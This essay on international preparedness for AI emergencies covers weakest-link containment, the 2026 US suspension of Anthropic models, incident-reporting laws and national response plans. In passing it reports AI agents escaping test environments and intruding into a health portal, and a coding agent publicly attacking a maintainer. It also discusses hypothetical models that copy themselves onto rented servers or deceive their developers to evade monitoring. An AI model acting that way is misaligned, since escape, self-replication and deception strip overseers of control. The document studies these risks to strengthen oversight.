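Public goods benefit everyone, whether or not they have paid, and one person can enjoy them without leaving less for others. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett explains that whether countries succeed in providing such goods depends on how their efforts combine. For a "best-shot" good, only the largest effort matters. Researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines, for example, and the whole world could then use the knowledge. For a "summation" good, such as cutting greenhouse gases, the efforts add up.

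The outcome for a "weakest-link" good depends on the country that does the least. Eradicating a disease is the clearest case, since a virus that still circulates in one country can return to all the others. Barrett also includes defence against bioterrorism, because a pathogen released anywhere would endanger people everywhere.

Efforts to contain a dangerous AI model could also fail because of a failure in one country. If the model can copy itself, or criminals can copy it, a single surviving copy may be enough to start the problem again. Suppose that 20 countries must each contain the model, and that each has a 95 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. For the group to have a 95 per cent chance, each country would need a chance of about 99.7 per cent.

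The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Countries do not succeed or fail independently, because many use the same software and follow the same technical advice. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance of success would be 95 per cent. Their abilities also differ. If 19 countries were 99 per cent reliable and the last were 50 per cent reliable, the overall chance of success would be about 41 per cent. Making the 19 strong countries perfect would raise this to just 50 per cent, but bringing the weak one up to their level would raise it to 82 per cent.

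The result depends most on the assumption that every country must succeed. If success in any 18 of the 20 countries were enough, the chance of overall success would be about 92 per cent. In practice, a country that failed at first might also try again, perhaps with help from its neighbours.

Only some AI emergencies would have a weakest link. A pathogen that spreads between people would have one, and a small model that could survive on ordinary computers might too. With the PHP flaws, a country that was slow to install the fix left its own websites exposed and perhaps gave attackers some machines to work from, but the fix still worked elsewhere. Writing the fix was a best-shot good, since one group of developers did it for everyone. If a model is so large that it runs only in big data centres, countries without them cannot be weak links in containing it.

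Governments have poor incentives to strengthen the weakest link. Barrett observes that a country that prevents a bioterrorist attack gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit, and cannot rely on others to do the same. It is therefore likely to spend too little on prevention and more on protecting itself, such as by stockpiling vaccines. Mengesha sees a similar problem in AI preparedness, where a few organisations would bear the costs and many would share the benefits. Mengesha also cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed, when they were unsure how much was needed or how bad the disaster would be, and governments face both uncertainties with AI.

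Yet a weak link gives richer countries a selfish reason to help poorer ones. The campaign to eradicate smallpox used about $100 million in outside aid over roughly ten years, and Barrett cites an estimate that eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Rich countries gained because they could stop vaccinating. Even so, the campaign nearly failed. It also had years to train people and correct mistakes, whereas money sent after an AI emergency began could not create a competent cyber team within days.

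A state that does not trust its neighbours' preparations can try to cut itself off. Boin calls this "decoupling" and notes that engineers already isolate computer systems to protect them from viruses and hackers. A government could block a foreign AI service or tell power companies to disconnect from the internet without another country's permission. This might be a very good way to gain a few hours. But it would do harm if hospitals could not reach records stored abroad, and it would do nothing about a disease that travellers had already brought in.

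### States that depend on others

Most countries have no frontier developer and no very large data centres. The companies that build the models and supply the cloud computing are mostly in the United States and China, as Chatham House points out, and developing countries rely on those two countries for the technology. Regulators in many richer countries also lack the computers and expertise to examine a frontier model themselves. In an emergency, all these governments would need a foreign company to tell them what the model could do, and perhaps to switch it off. They could still treat the injured, repair networks and arrest suspects on their own territory.

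States also depend on others to keep useful models running. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to stop any foreign national, even inside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most powerful models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably tell users' nationalities. Some news reports described this effect incorrectly. Euronews (2026), for example, said that the company had cut off users outside the United States.

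Anthropic received the order at 5.21 p.m., Washington time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that messaged Fable about once a minute, and Fable stopped answering at 9.59 p.m. So one government shut down a widely used model around the world in less than five hours.

The government had apparently learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an interest in saying so, and the government did not publish its letter, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the order was justified.

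Diplomacy was much slower. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union still had no access almost two weeks after the order, despite talks with the White House. The United States lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Mythos returned that day for a small group of approved organisations, and Fable for the public on 1 July. These talks were about access to a product, and Washington may simply have been unwilling to give way. Governments would probably move faster if lives were at stake, but the allies had no way to make Washington hurry.

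The order also shows that stopping a model can itself cause problems. Defenders use Mythos and Fable to find and repair software flaws, and more than 100 American and allied cyber experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available, which must have softened the effect. If hospitals or banks in thirty countries came to rely on one model, an American order to switch it off could contain an emergency in one place but start another abroad. A government that might have to give such an order would do well to find out beforehand who uses the model and what they could use instead.

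Many Europeans concluded that they needed their own AI. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) describes the order as the first use of what some had called an American "kill switch". Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council proposed measures for greater European autonomy in *Dependence Day?* (2026). A European model would protect Europe against another cut-off but would not give European governments control over a dangerous model in California or Shanghai.

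Some of these countries do have power over the supply of chips. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and the German Marshall Fund lists Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea among the countries with important roles in the supply chain. This power gives them influence in negotiations about rules, but it would be of little use in an emergency lasting hours or days, because withholding future chips would not shut down those already running.

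### Could the United States handle most cases?

Other countries' weaknesses may not matter much, because most AI computers and developers are in the United States. In May 2025 the country had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large groups of AI chips, and China had another 15 per cent, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of their data centres are abroad, but the American government can put pressure on their head offices, and in June it got a model withdrawn in one evening.

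This objection is largely right for a model that runs only on an American company's servers. Once someone had recognised what was happening in July, the United States would not have needed a treaty or a foreign partner to stop OpenAI's agents. It might also be able to deal with an escaped model so large that few data centres elsewhere could run it. These cases include some of the loss-of-control scenarios that worry researchers most, so the United States' preparation matters more than any other country's.

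The objection is much weaker once copies have spread. If Epoch AI's shares applied to all 17.1 million H100 equivalents, about 1.7 million would be outside both the United States and China. At eight chips per copy, that would be enough for more than 200,000 copies of the large model imagined earlier, and smaller models need far fewer chips. These estimates are rough because they combine different datasets and dates.

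RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three exercises in which senior officials played cabinet ministers. At first they faced criminals misusing a fictional government-backed model. The organisers then introduced an equally capable open-weight rival with few safeguards, and the ministers lost their earlier leverage. Because the organisers wrote the scenario that way, the exercises do not show how likely it is, but it is plausible. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that Chinese models can already do most of what Fable 5 does, and American export controls cannot reach them.

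A joint response by the United States and China would cover about 90 per cent of the computing power and most of the leading developers. But the two governments would have to trust each other's account of events within hours. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry through international agreements. A narrow agreement to warn each other and shut down particular systems might be easier to accept, but its success would not show that either state could manage alone, because it would still depend on cooperation.

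Switching off the AI system would also leave other countries with much of the harm to deal with. If the system had helped someone release a pathogen, health workers in Lagos and Jakarta would still have to treat patients and trace infections, even if the United States controlled the data centres. After a cyberattack, each country's engineers would have to restore its power stations and hospitals. The United States could help, but it might have the same problems at home and would probably attend to those first.

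The American share of computing power may also fall. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the country's lead fragile because limited electricity, permitting and political opposition are slowing data centre construction in the United States, while China and the Gulf states are building more. Companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres this year. If more of that money is spent outside the United States, Washington will be able to stop fewer dangerous models on its own.

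## Would anyone notice in time and raise the alarm?

A government can ask for help abroad only once it knows something is wrong. In many AI emergencies, the earliest evidence would be in a company's records, and several people would have to pass it on before another government heard about it.

### From a company's logs to a foreign government

Suppose a monitoring program at an American developer flags a large, unexplained transfer from the servers that hold a model's weights. An engineer has to read the alert and recognise that the transfer is a theft rather than a routine backup. Managers have to believe the engineer, and lawyers have to decide whether the law requires a report. An official at a state agency or in Brussels then has to understand the report and pass it to a national government, which has to decide whether to warn anyone abroad.

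The warning can stop at any of these points. In June 2026, OpenAI staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. In one case that Gomez and colleagues studied, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting.

Gomez and colleagues argue that developers hold almost all the early evidence of danger but have the least incentive to report it. The people who could recognise the harm, such as doctors or the police, cannot see the event that led to it. This is a good argument for compulsory reporting, but sometimes developers have no evidence to report. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* mentions state-run influence campaigns that left no trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists uncovered them.

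The law does least to ensure the last step, in which one government warns another. California's SB 53 lets officials send a company's report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's law lets officials share reports with "other governmental entities", which may include foreign governments, but does not require them to. The September agreement between the United States and China does not define "incident".

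The EU has a firmer rule for some high-risk AI systems, shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, must promptly pass incident reports to the member state where the company or its legal representative is based. If an American company had its representative in Ireland and its system disrupted hospitals in Poland, the AI Office would send the report to Ireland. Irish officials could then warn Poland, but this rule would not require them to.

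### What developers must report, and when

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The deadlines in days come from a Code of Practice, which developers may follow as one way to show that they comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

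| Rules | What a developer must report | First report due | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days | Same |
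| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| California and New York | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

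New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
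- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. If a developer learned that a thief was about to use its stolen model to attack a hospital, the rule, read literally, would not require the developer to tell anyone until somebody had been hurt. The developer would probably call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

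All these deadlines start only when the company learns of an incident. In Europe and New York a reasonable suspicion is enough to start them, and European developers can submit an incomplete first report. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises this as a duty "to report what is known". If a five-day rule had covered OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian health portal, Canberra would have heard by 16 August instead of 10 September, but the rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed.

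Even a report filed on time could come too late. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours to report, and a process that doubles every six hours would grow 4,096-fold in that time.

California has no systematic way to verify that companies comply and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests, and even legislators may receive redacted copies, CalMatters (2025) reported. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, outsiders have little idea how many incidents developers have reported or how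 quickly.

The victim of an attack may also report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office must review reports from developers and may ignore the rest. That is an odd priority, given that Hugging Face recognised July's attack before OpenAI did.

### Which EU duties apply now

The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and running power grids, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The European Commission had expected providers of high-risk systems to start reporting serious incidents in August 2026. The Omnibus did not directly postpone the article containing this duty, but the duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the rules that define them begin.

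The duties on general-purpose models, which matter more for extreme risks, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

However, the Act leaves a large gap because it does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company's most dangerous model may well be one it has not released. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the company could argue that the Act did not apply. The voluntary Code does ask developers to track serious incidents throughout a model's life, but it cannot extend the law.

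### Why confirmed harm comes too late

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights on 1 March and the developer notices on 3 March. Over the next weeks, the thief removes the model's safeguards and sells copies. On 20 May, a buyer uses one to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. In July, investigators establish that the buyer used the stolen model.

On 3 March the police would have had one thief to look for, but by July copies of the model could be anywhere. Under California's definition, the theft became a critical safety incident only when the patient died. The developer could not have known this until July, so its 15 days to report would start only then. If investigators never connected the death to the stolen model, the developer might never have to report the theft.

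Loss of control raises the same difficulty. An escaped model that is quietly copying itself onto rented computers is easiest to stop before it has hurt anyone, but at that stage the California and New York laws would generally not require a report. The exception is a model that escaped by deceiving its developer, because deception is the only trigger for reporting in either law that does not depend on harm. The July breach injured nobody, so California would have required a report only if the agents' behaviour counted as deceiving OpenAI, which is debatable.

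Gomez and colleagues propose requiring a warning before any harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. Health law already works this way for a few diseases, such as smallpox, which countries must report from the first case.

They say that California's trigger for stolen weights includes property damage. The definition that governs developers' reports is narrower and covers only death or bodily injury. They also say that European law requires harm in nearly every case, but the Code of Practice makes this less clear. The incidents listed under its five-day deadline include the theft of weights and even a model's removal of its own weights. However, the Code's glossary on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives priority to the Act's definitions,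 and the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to. A cautious developer would report a theft within five days, but a reluctant one could argue that there was nothing to report until the theft led to harm.

An earlier draft of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, had a better rule. It would have required developers to report the theft or escape of weights within 72 hours if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final law replaced this with California's definition.

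### Eight questions and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether rules for escalating AI incidents would catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They drew on AI law and on the rules of other fields, including health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduced 27 possible factors to eight criteria. An assessor applies them in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
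3. Did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, and was the harm at least "severe", which is level 4 of 5?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
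7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Each incident has one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that governments need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. An incident qualifies for escalation if it meets one of the conditions for immediate action, or if it causes severe harm and needs coordination across borders.

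The list leaves out whether anyone intended the harm, because responders rarely know the intent early on and it does not change the need to cooperate. This is sensible because it would let a government send a warning before working out whether it faces an accident or an attack.

The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents:

| Incident | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Chinese-linked group uses Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
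| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes its database | Alert |
| Chatbot users show signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| Coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard |
| Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
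| OpenAI allegedly fails to report a future school shooter | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| Pro-Russian websites plant propaganda in chatbots' training data | Escalate |

Gomez and colleagues conclude that the criteria work reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI's role is clear. Their main example is the espionage campaign, which they say met a condition for immediate escalation. It is not obvious which condition it met, because the case involved no weapon of mass destruction and no stolen weights, and Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign.

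The researchers propose no exclusions of their own, but they follow existing law, which often exempts military AI. This is also a concern, because another government might easily mistake an accident with a military system for an attack, so a warning may be most valuable in such cases.

### One incident, step by step

At the peak, users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour with Grok, some of them of children.

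AI helped to cause the harm because Grok generated the images, though it is impossible to know whether someone would have made any particular image, or a similar one, without Grok. No legal exclusion applies, and the conditions for immediate escalation are not met. Gomez and colleagues suggest that one image might score 2 or 3 for severity, so an assessor who looked at the images separately would never find that the threshold had been met.

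Under the rule on shared causes, however, the assessor treats all the images as one incident, because they came from the same feature. Gomez and colleagues rate its severity at 4 or 5, and containing it presumably requires coordination because the victims and the people sharing the images live in many countries, so the result is "escalate".

But the paper contradicts itself here. Another passage rates the Grok case at level 3 in several categories of harm and level 4 in none, because the severity scales do not adequately capture distress or loss of dignity. The framework has no way to add the categories together, and its own rules say that a level 3 incident that crosses borders should produce an alert rather than an escalation. The psychological harm case has the same problem, so two of the five escalations are doubtful. Coordination may also have been unnecessary in the Grok case, because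 the developer could have switched off the feature without help, although it could not have recalled pictures that people had already copied.

Because of this inconsistency, two governments facing an emergency could apply the same criteria to the same facts, and only one of them would raise the alarm.

### How much the test can show

The sample is small, and the researchers chose the ten incidents to cover different kinds of risk, so the results do not show that half of all AI incidents need an international response. The two Russian cases also overlap, as they share an entry in the AI Incident Database.

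A more serious limitation is that Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework. They had no independent set of answers to check its results against, so when they write that it "correctly" caught an incident, they mean the framework agreed with their own judgement. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and recommend exercises involving several organisations. I would put more weight on a test in which officials from different countries classified the same incidents without seeing one another's answers.

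All ten incidents were already public, so the test cannot show how many go unnoticed. It also included no harmless events, so it cannot measure the rate of false alarms. The researchers' analysis of the laws is stronger evidence, because anyone can check it against the legal texts.

### Why triggers miss things

A trigger's reliability depends on the data and definitions behind it. If regulators wanted a warning when chatbots cause much more psychological harm than usual, companies would need to monitor conversations continuously and agree on what counts as harm before anyone could set a threshold. At present, OpenAI counts users with certain psychiatric risk factors, while Anthropic measures how often conversations could seriously "disempower" people. Regulators cannot add these figures together because they measure different things.

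Gomez and colleagues identify four features of current rules that cause incidents to be missed, including the requirement for confirmed harm and the practice of assessing each incident alone. SB 53's threshold for catastrophe refers to a "single incident", whereas EU financial rules require firms to assess computer failures with the same root cause together. An attacker who probed 50 power companies using several developers' models might cause 50 minor incidents, and no developer would see more than a few of them.

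Some thresholds are also impractical to test. An engineer can check within hours whether a file has left the company's systems, but not whether an incident infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion are much clearer, but so high that they exclude moderately serious events. Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance.

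Finally, the rules assume that an incident has a beginning and an end. A trigger based on an ongoing problem, such as psychological harm from chatbots, would always be on. Gomez and colleagues propose reacting to abnormal changes instead, as banks do when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance. This would require a reliable baseline, which does not exist yet.

### The price of a false alarm

Wider triggers would catch more emergencies but produce more false alarms. How much evidence a government should demand depends on what it intends to do. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is genuine, *L* the loss that acting early would prevent, and *C* the loss that acting unnecessarily would cause. Acting is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, if *p* is greater than *C*/(*L* + *C*).

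Suppose early action would prevent $1 billion of damage. If shutting down a widely used model by mistake would cost $500 million, the government should be at least 33 per cent sure that the threat is real before doing it. If a needless round of calls to other governments would cost $10,000, a one in 100,000 chance is enough to justify the calls.

This calculation treats each alarm separately, but people who receive too many stop paying attention. If developers recorded 100,000 suspicious events a year, of which ten were dangerous, and their monitoring flagged 90 per cent of the dangerous events and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, governments would receive nine genuine warnings and about 1,000 false ones, or nearly three a day. Officials would soon assume that each alert was false. Someone therefore has to filter the alerts before they cross a border, though every filter takes time and may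 discard a genuine warning.

A warning can also cause harm. Other criminals might learn from news of a theft that a powerful model is for sale, and a company might lose customers over an incident that turns out to be trivial. A disputed warning can prompt a drastic response, as in June, when the American order against Fable 5 led to the model's withdrawal worldwide for more than two weeks.

These drawbacks are a reason to separate the warning from the response. Governments could hear about a suspected theft of model weights within hours, then wait for better evidence before shutting anything down. Gomez and colleagues' "alert" would suit this, but under their framework stolen weights and loss of control go straight to "escalate". That seems right for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but excessive for an agent that escapes a test environment and stops when an engineer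 switches it off. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments several times in 2026, and if each escape had triggered an emergency meeting of thirty governments, most of them would have stopped responding by now.

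## Which governments have a plan for an AI emergency?

A warning helps only if the government that receives it knows who will lead the response, whom to call and who can order a system shut down. The Australian campaigners Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler, writing in Open Forum, call China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a plan, because several governments now have documents that mention AI emergencies. There is much less evidence that these governments have the staff, money and practice to respond to one.

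### China

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 covers disasters of every kind. It mentions AI only in a list of areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues read this mention as a sign that the authorities take catastrophic AI risks seriously. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should set up systems for early warning and emergency response to keep AI under control.

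But a list of dangers to watch for does not settle who would deal with an escaped model. Officials would rely on the general emergency system that China has built since the early 2000s, which includes the Emergency Response Law and its four phases. They have used this system in natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics, so China has practice in mobilising people and supplies. The system would probably help more with a damaged power grid or a disease outbreak than with finding copies of a model.

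The details specific to AI come from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which published draft emergency guidance for generative AI services in December 2024 and issued the guidance in September 2025. It divides incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and grades them at four levels of severity. Under the guidance, companies should invest in preparation, monitor their services continuously, respond quickly to incidents and review their performance afterwards.

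TC260 wrote this guidance for companies that provide AI services, so it is closer to a company manual than a government plan. It may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, like the main one in the Hugging Face breach. The committee does recognise the larger danger in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, where it added preventing loss of control to the principles in 2025.

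Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for AI emergencies remains underdeveloped. They have a reason to stress this gap because they are arguing for a new duty on developers, but their reading fits the documents. China has identified the problem more explicitly than most countries, but we cannot tell from public documents whether its officials have rehearsed a response.

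### What the United States has added since 2024

When Wasil and colleagues examined the US government's readiness in 2024, they found that the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of how well the country can cope with disasters, included no AI-related risks. In one of their scenarios, employees at a leading developer fear that a new model is dangerous, but they do not know which officials to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The officials are thinking mostly about misuse and competition with China.

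The researchers recommended a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with developers' employees, and inspectors based inside the companies, as nuclear plants have. They also wanted a dedicated unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. The government would write plans for particular scenarios, decide in advance what would trigger them, and hold regular drills.

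The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took up a small part of this agenda. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan recommended adding AI to the standards, response frameworks and equipment of incident response teams. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing AI, would do this work with industry. The plan also called for updating the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyber incident. Agencies' security chiefs would have to consult their AI and privacy officials, as well as CAISI, according to the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*.

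These sensible changes would help an agency whose own AI system had a security flaw, but they would do less for one that learned a private company's unreleased model had escaped. They are also recommendations, so their value depends on whether anyone has carried them out.

The Future Society, which campaigns for better preparedness, finds that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. For example, tests might show that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers' safety policies often set out what the company would do then, but the government has no equivalent. The Future Society adds that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. State laws require developers to report some incidents, but the organisation points out that "reporting is not response". A secret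 federal plan could exist, but it would be of limited use to the companies and state officials who had to carry it out.

### The plan for a "black"-level cyberattack

In November 2026, amid warnings that AI lets hackers move faster than defenders, Newsweek reported that the United States had plans for a catastrophic "black"-level cyberattack. The story described existing cyberattack plans, not a new plan for AI. A Greek newspaper's account of it, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), identifies the source as the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which dates from 2016, and a draft update from December 2024.

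The update came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the protection of civilian networks. CISA (2024) gave the public until 14 February 2025 to comment. Twenty-one months later, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος still described the update as a draft.

"Black" is the top of a six-level scale that starts at white, for trivial or unconfirmed incidents. SecurityWeek describes a black incident as an imminent threat to "wide-scale critical infrastructure services". The scale also covers threats to government stability and people's lives. But there is no separate plan for black incidents. Under CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), the same arrangements apply to all "significant" incidents, which are those at level 3 (orange) or above.

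Under these arrangements, CISA helps victims protect their systems, the FBI and the Justice Department investigate the attackers, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. The Cyber Unified Coordination Group brings the agencies together to agree on a response. A private company that is attacked runs its own recovery, and the plan is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. CISA describes the plan as a flexible framework and says it cannot give step-by-step instructions because every incident is different.

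The plan would be more useful in some AI emergencies than in others, because it applies only to events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers and data. An AI-driven attack on a power grid clearly qualifies, and so does the theft of model weights, which are confidential data. A model that had escaped and was renting servers with money it had earned might not qualify, since it would not necessarily be damaging anyone's computers. The plan would certainly not cover the use of a chatbot to develop a pathogen. If a cyberattack cut off a city's water, the plan would cover only the computers, and other agencies would manage the shortage under separate procedures.

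Another weakness of the plan is that CISA coordinates the national response but has no clear power to direct other agencies, as Andrew Faulhaber, a visiting fellow at the Washington think tank CSIS, points out in *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*. He calls the coordination group an informal forum and proposes giving it a physical operations centre, partly because an attack might disrupt the phones and networks officials would need. Companies own most of the country's critical infrastructure and don't have to cooperate with the government except under a few regulations, contracts and emergency powers.

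The group may not meet. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, an article published by the US Army War College, examined three cyber incidents that affected the whole country. Two fell below the threshold for forming the group, which made coordination much harder. An AI emergency that began as several small break-ins could also fall below the threshold.

Despite these faults, the cyber plan has more practical support than any American plan for AI. CISA has incident response teams and runs a national exercise, Cyber Storm, every two years. If the secretary of homeland security declares a significant incident and finds that existing resources are inadequate, CISA can also draw on a special response and recovery fund. Adding AI scenarios to arrangements like these would probably be quicker than building a separate system, at least for emergencies that involve a cyberattack.

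### A smaller agency and a new task force

Job cuts have affected roughly a third of CISA's staff, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), which credits the figure to the news site Nextgov. Losing experienced staff matters especially in an unfamiliar emergency, because written procedures are less likely to fit.

On 26 October 2026 CISA published a new strategy that concentrates its resources on the infrastructure whose failure would do the most damage. The agency will give lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", meaning preparations that are useful whatever causes an emergency. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that CISA will begin reviewing its services within 60 days and will have 180 days to produce a plan for carrying out the strategy.

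With fewer staff, CISA has good reason to protect the power grid before less important systems. But general preparations are most valuable when nobody knows what to expect, as is usually the case with AI. The strategy promises to modernise planning and exercises, so the effect will depend on which services CISA cuts.

Responsibility for AI may also be moving to a new task force. On 4 October, President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). It could become the kind of emergency unit that Wasil and colleagues proposed. Clayton's office already coordinates intelligence under the cyber plan, and intelligence would help with attribution. But an intelligence chief does not normally run hospitals' computer systems or shut down data centres. The task force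 would still need to agree with CISA, the FBI and the Commerce Department on who does what, and the announcement alone is not evidence that they have agreed.

### The United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia

The British government publishes a National Risk Register of acute risks, which are sudden events that might need an emergency response. It treats AI instead as a chronic risk, a long-running problem that gradually weakens a society and that departments manage through ordinary policy, as they do antibiotic resistance. This suits some of AI's effects, such as the spread of misinformation, but the theft of a powerful model would be a sudden event. The register's entries on cyberattacks and pandemics would cover much of the damage that AI might cause, but officials would not learn from them how to reach a developer at night or who could order a model to be switched off.

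The register's method also tends to exclude new dangers. It leaves out events below a minimum likelihood, which officials estimate over only the next two years for deliberate attacks and five years for accidents. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year for the next five years and 2 per cent a year for the five after that. The total chance would be about 0.2 per cent over two years but about 10 per cent over ten. A short horizon makes sense for deciding what to stockpile this winter, but it works badly for a danger that may grow quickly, because training staff and passing laws can take longer than two years.

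Britain's main strength is its AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 frontier systems. Its staff could help ministers understand what a dangerous model can do. But a country could be very good at testing models without having prepared to manage an emergency.

The European Union has concentrated on rules for developers. The AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a formal power that many governments lack. That power does not reach downloaded copies of open-weight models. Developers that follow the Code of Practice must also estimate when their models will exceed the highest risk level they have defined. This could give governments months of notice if the estimates are good and someone uses them to prepare.

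Australia plans to handle AI incidents through its existing crisis management framework. Grundy and Sadler expect officials to treat them as cyber incidents by default, led by the cybersecurity minister. They object that a chatbot can coach someone through making a biological weapon without anyone breaching a computer system, so the wrong people would be handling the response. They want a separate AI crisis plan that would bring in developers, data centre operators and AI experts, who mostly do not know Australia's emergency managers.

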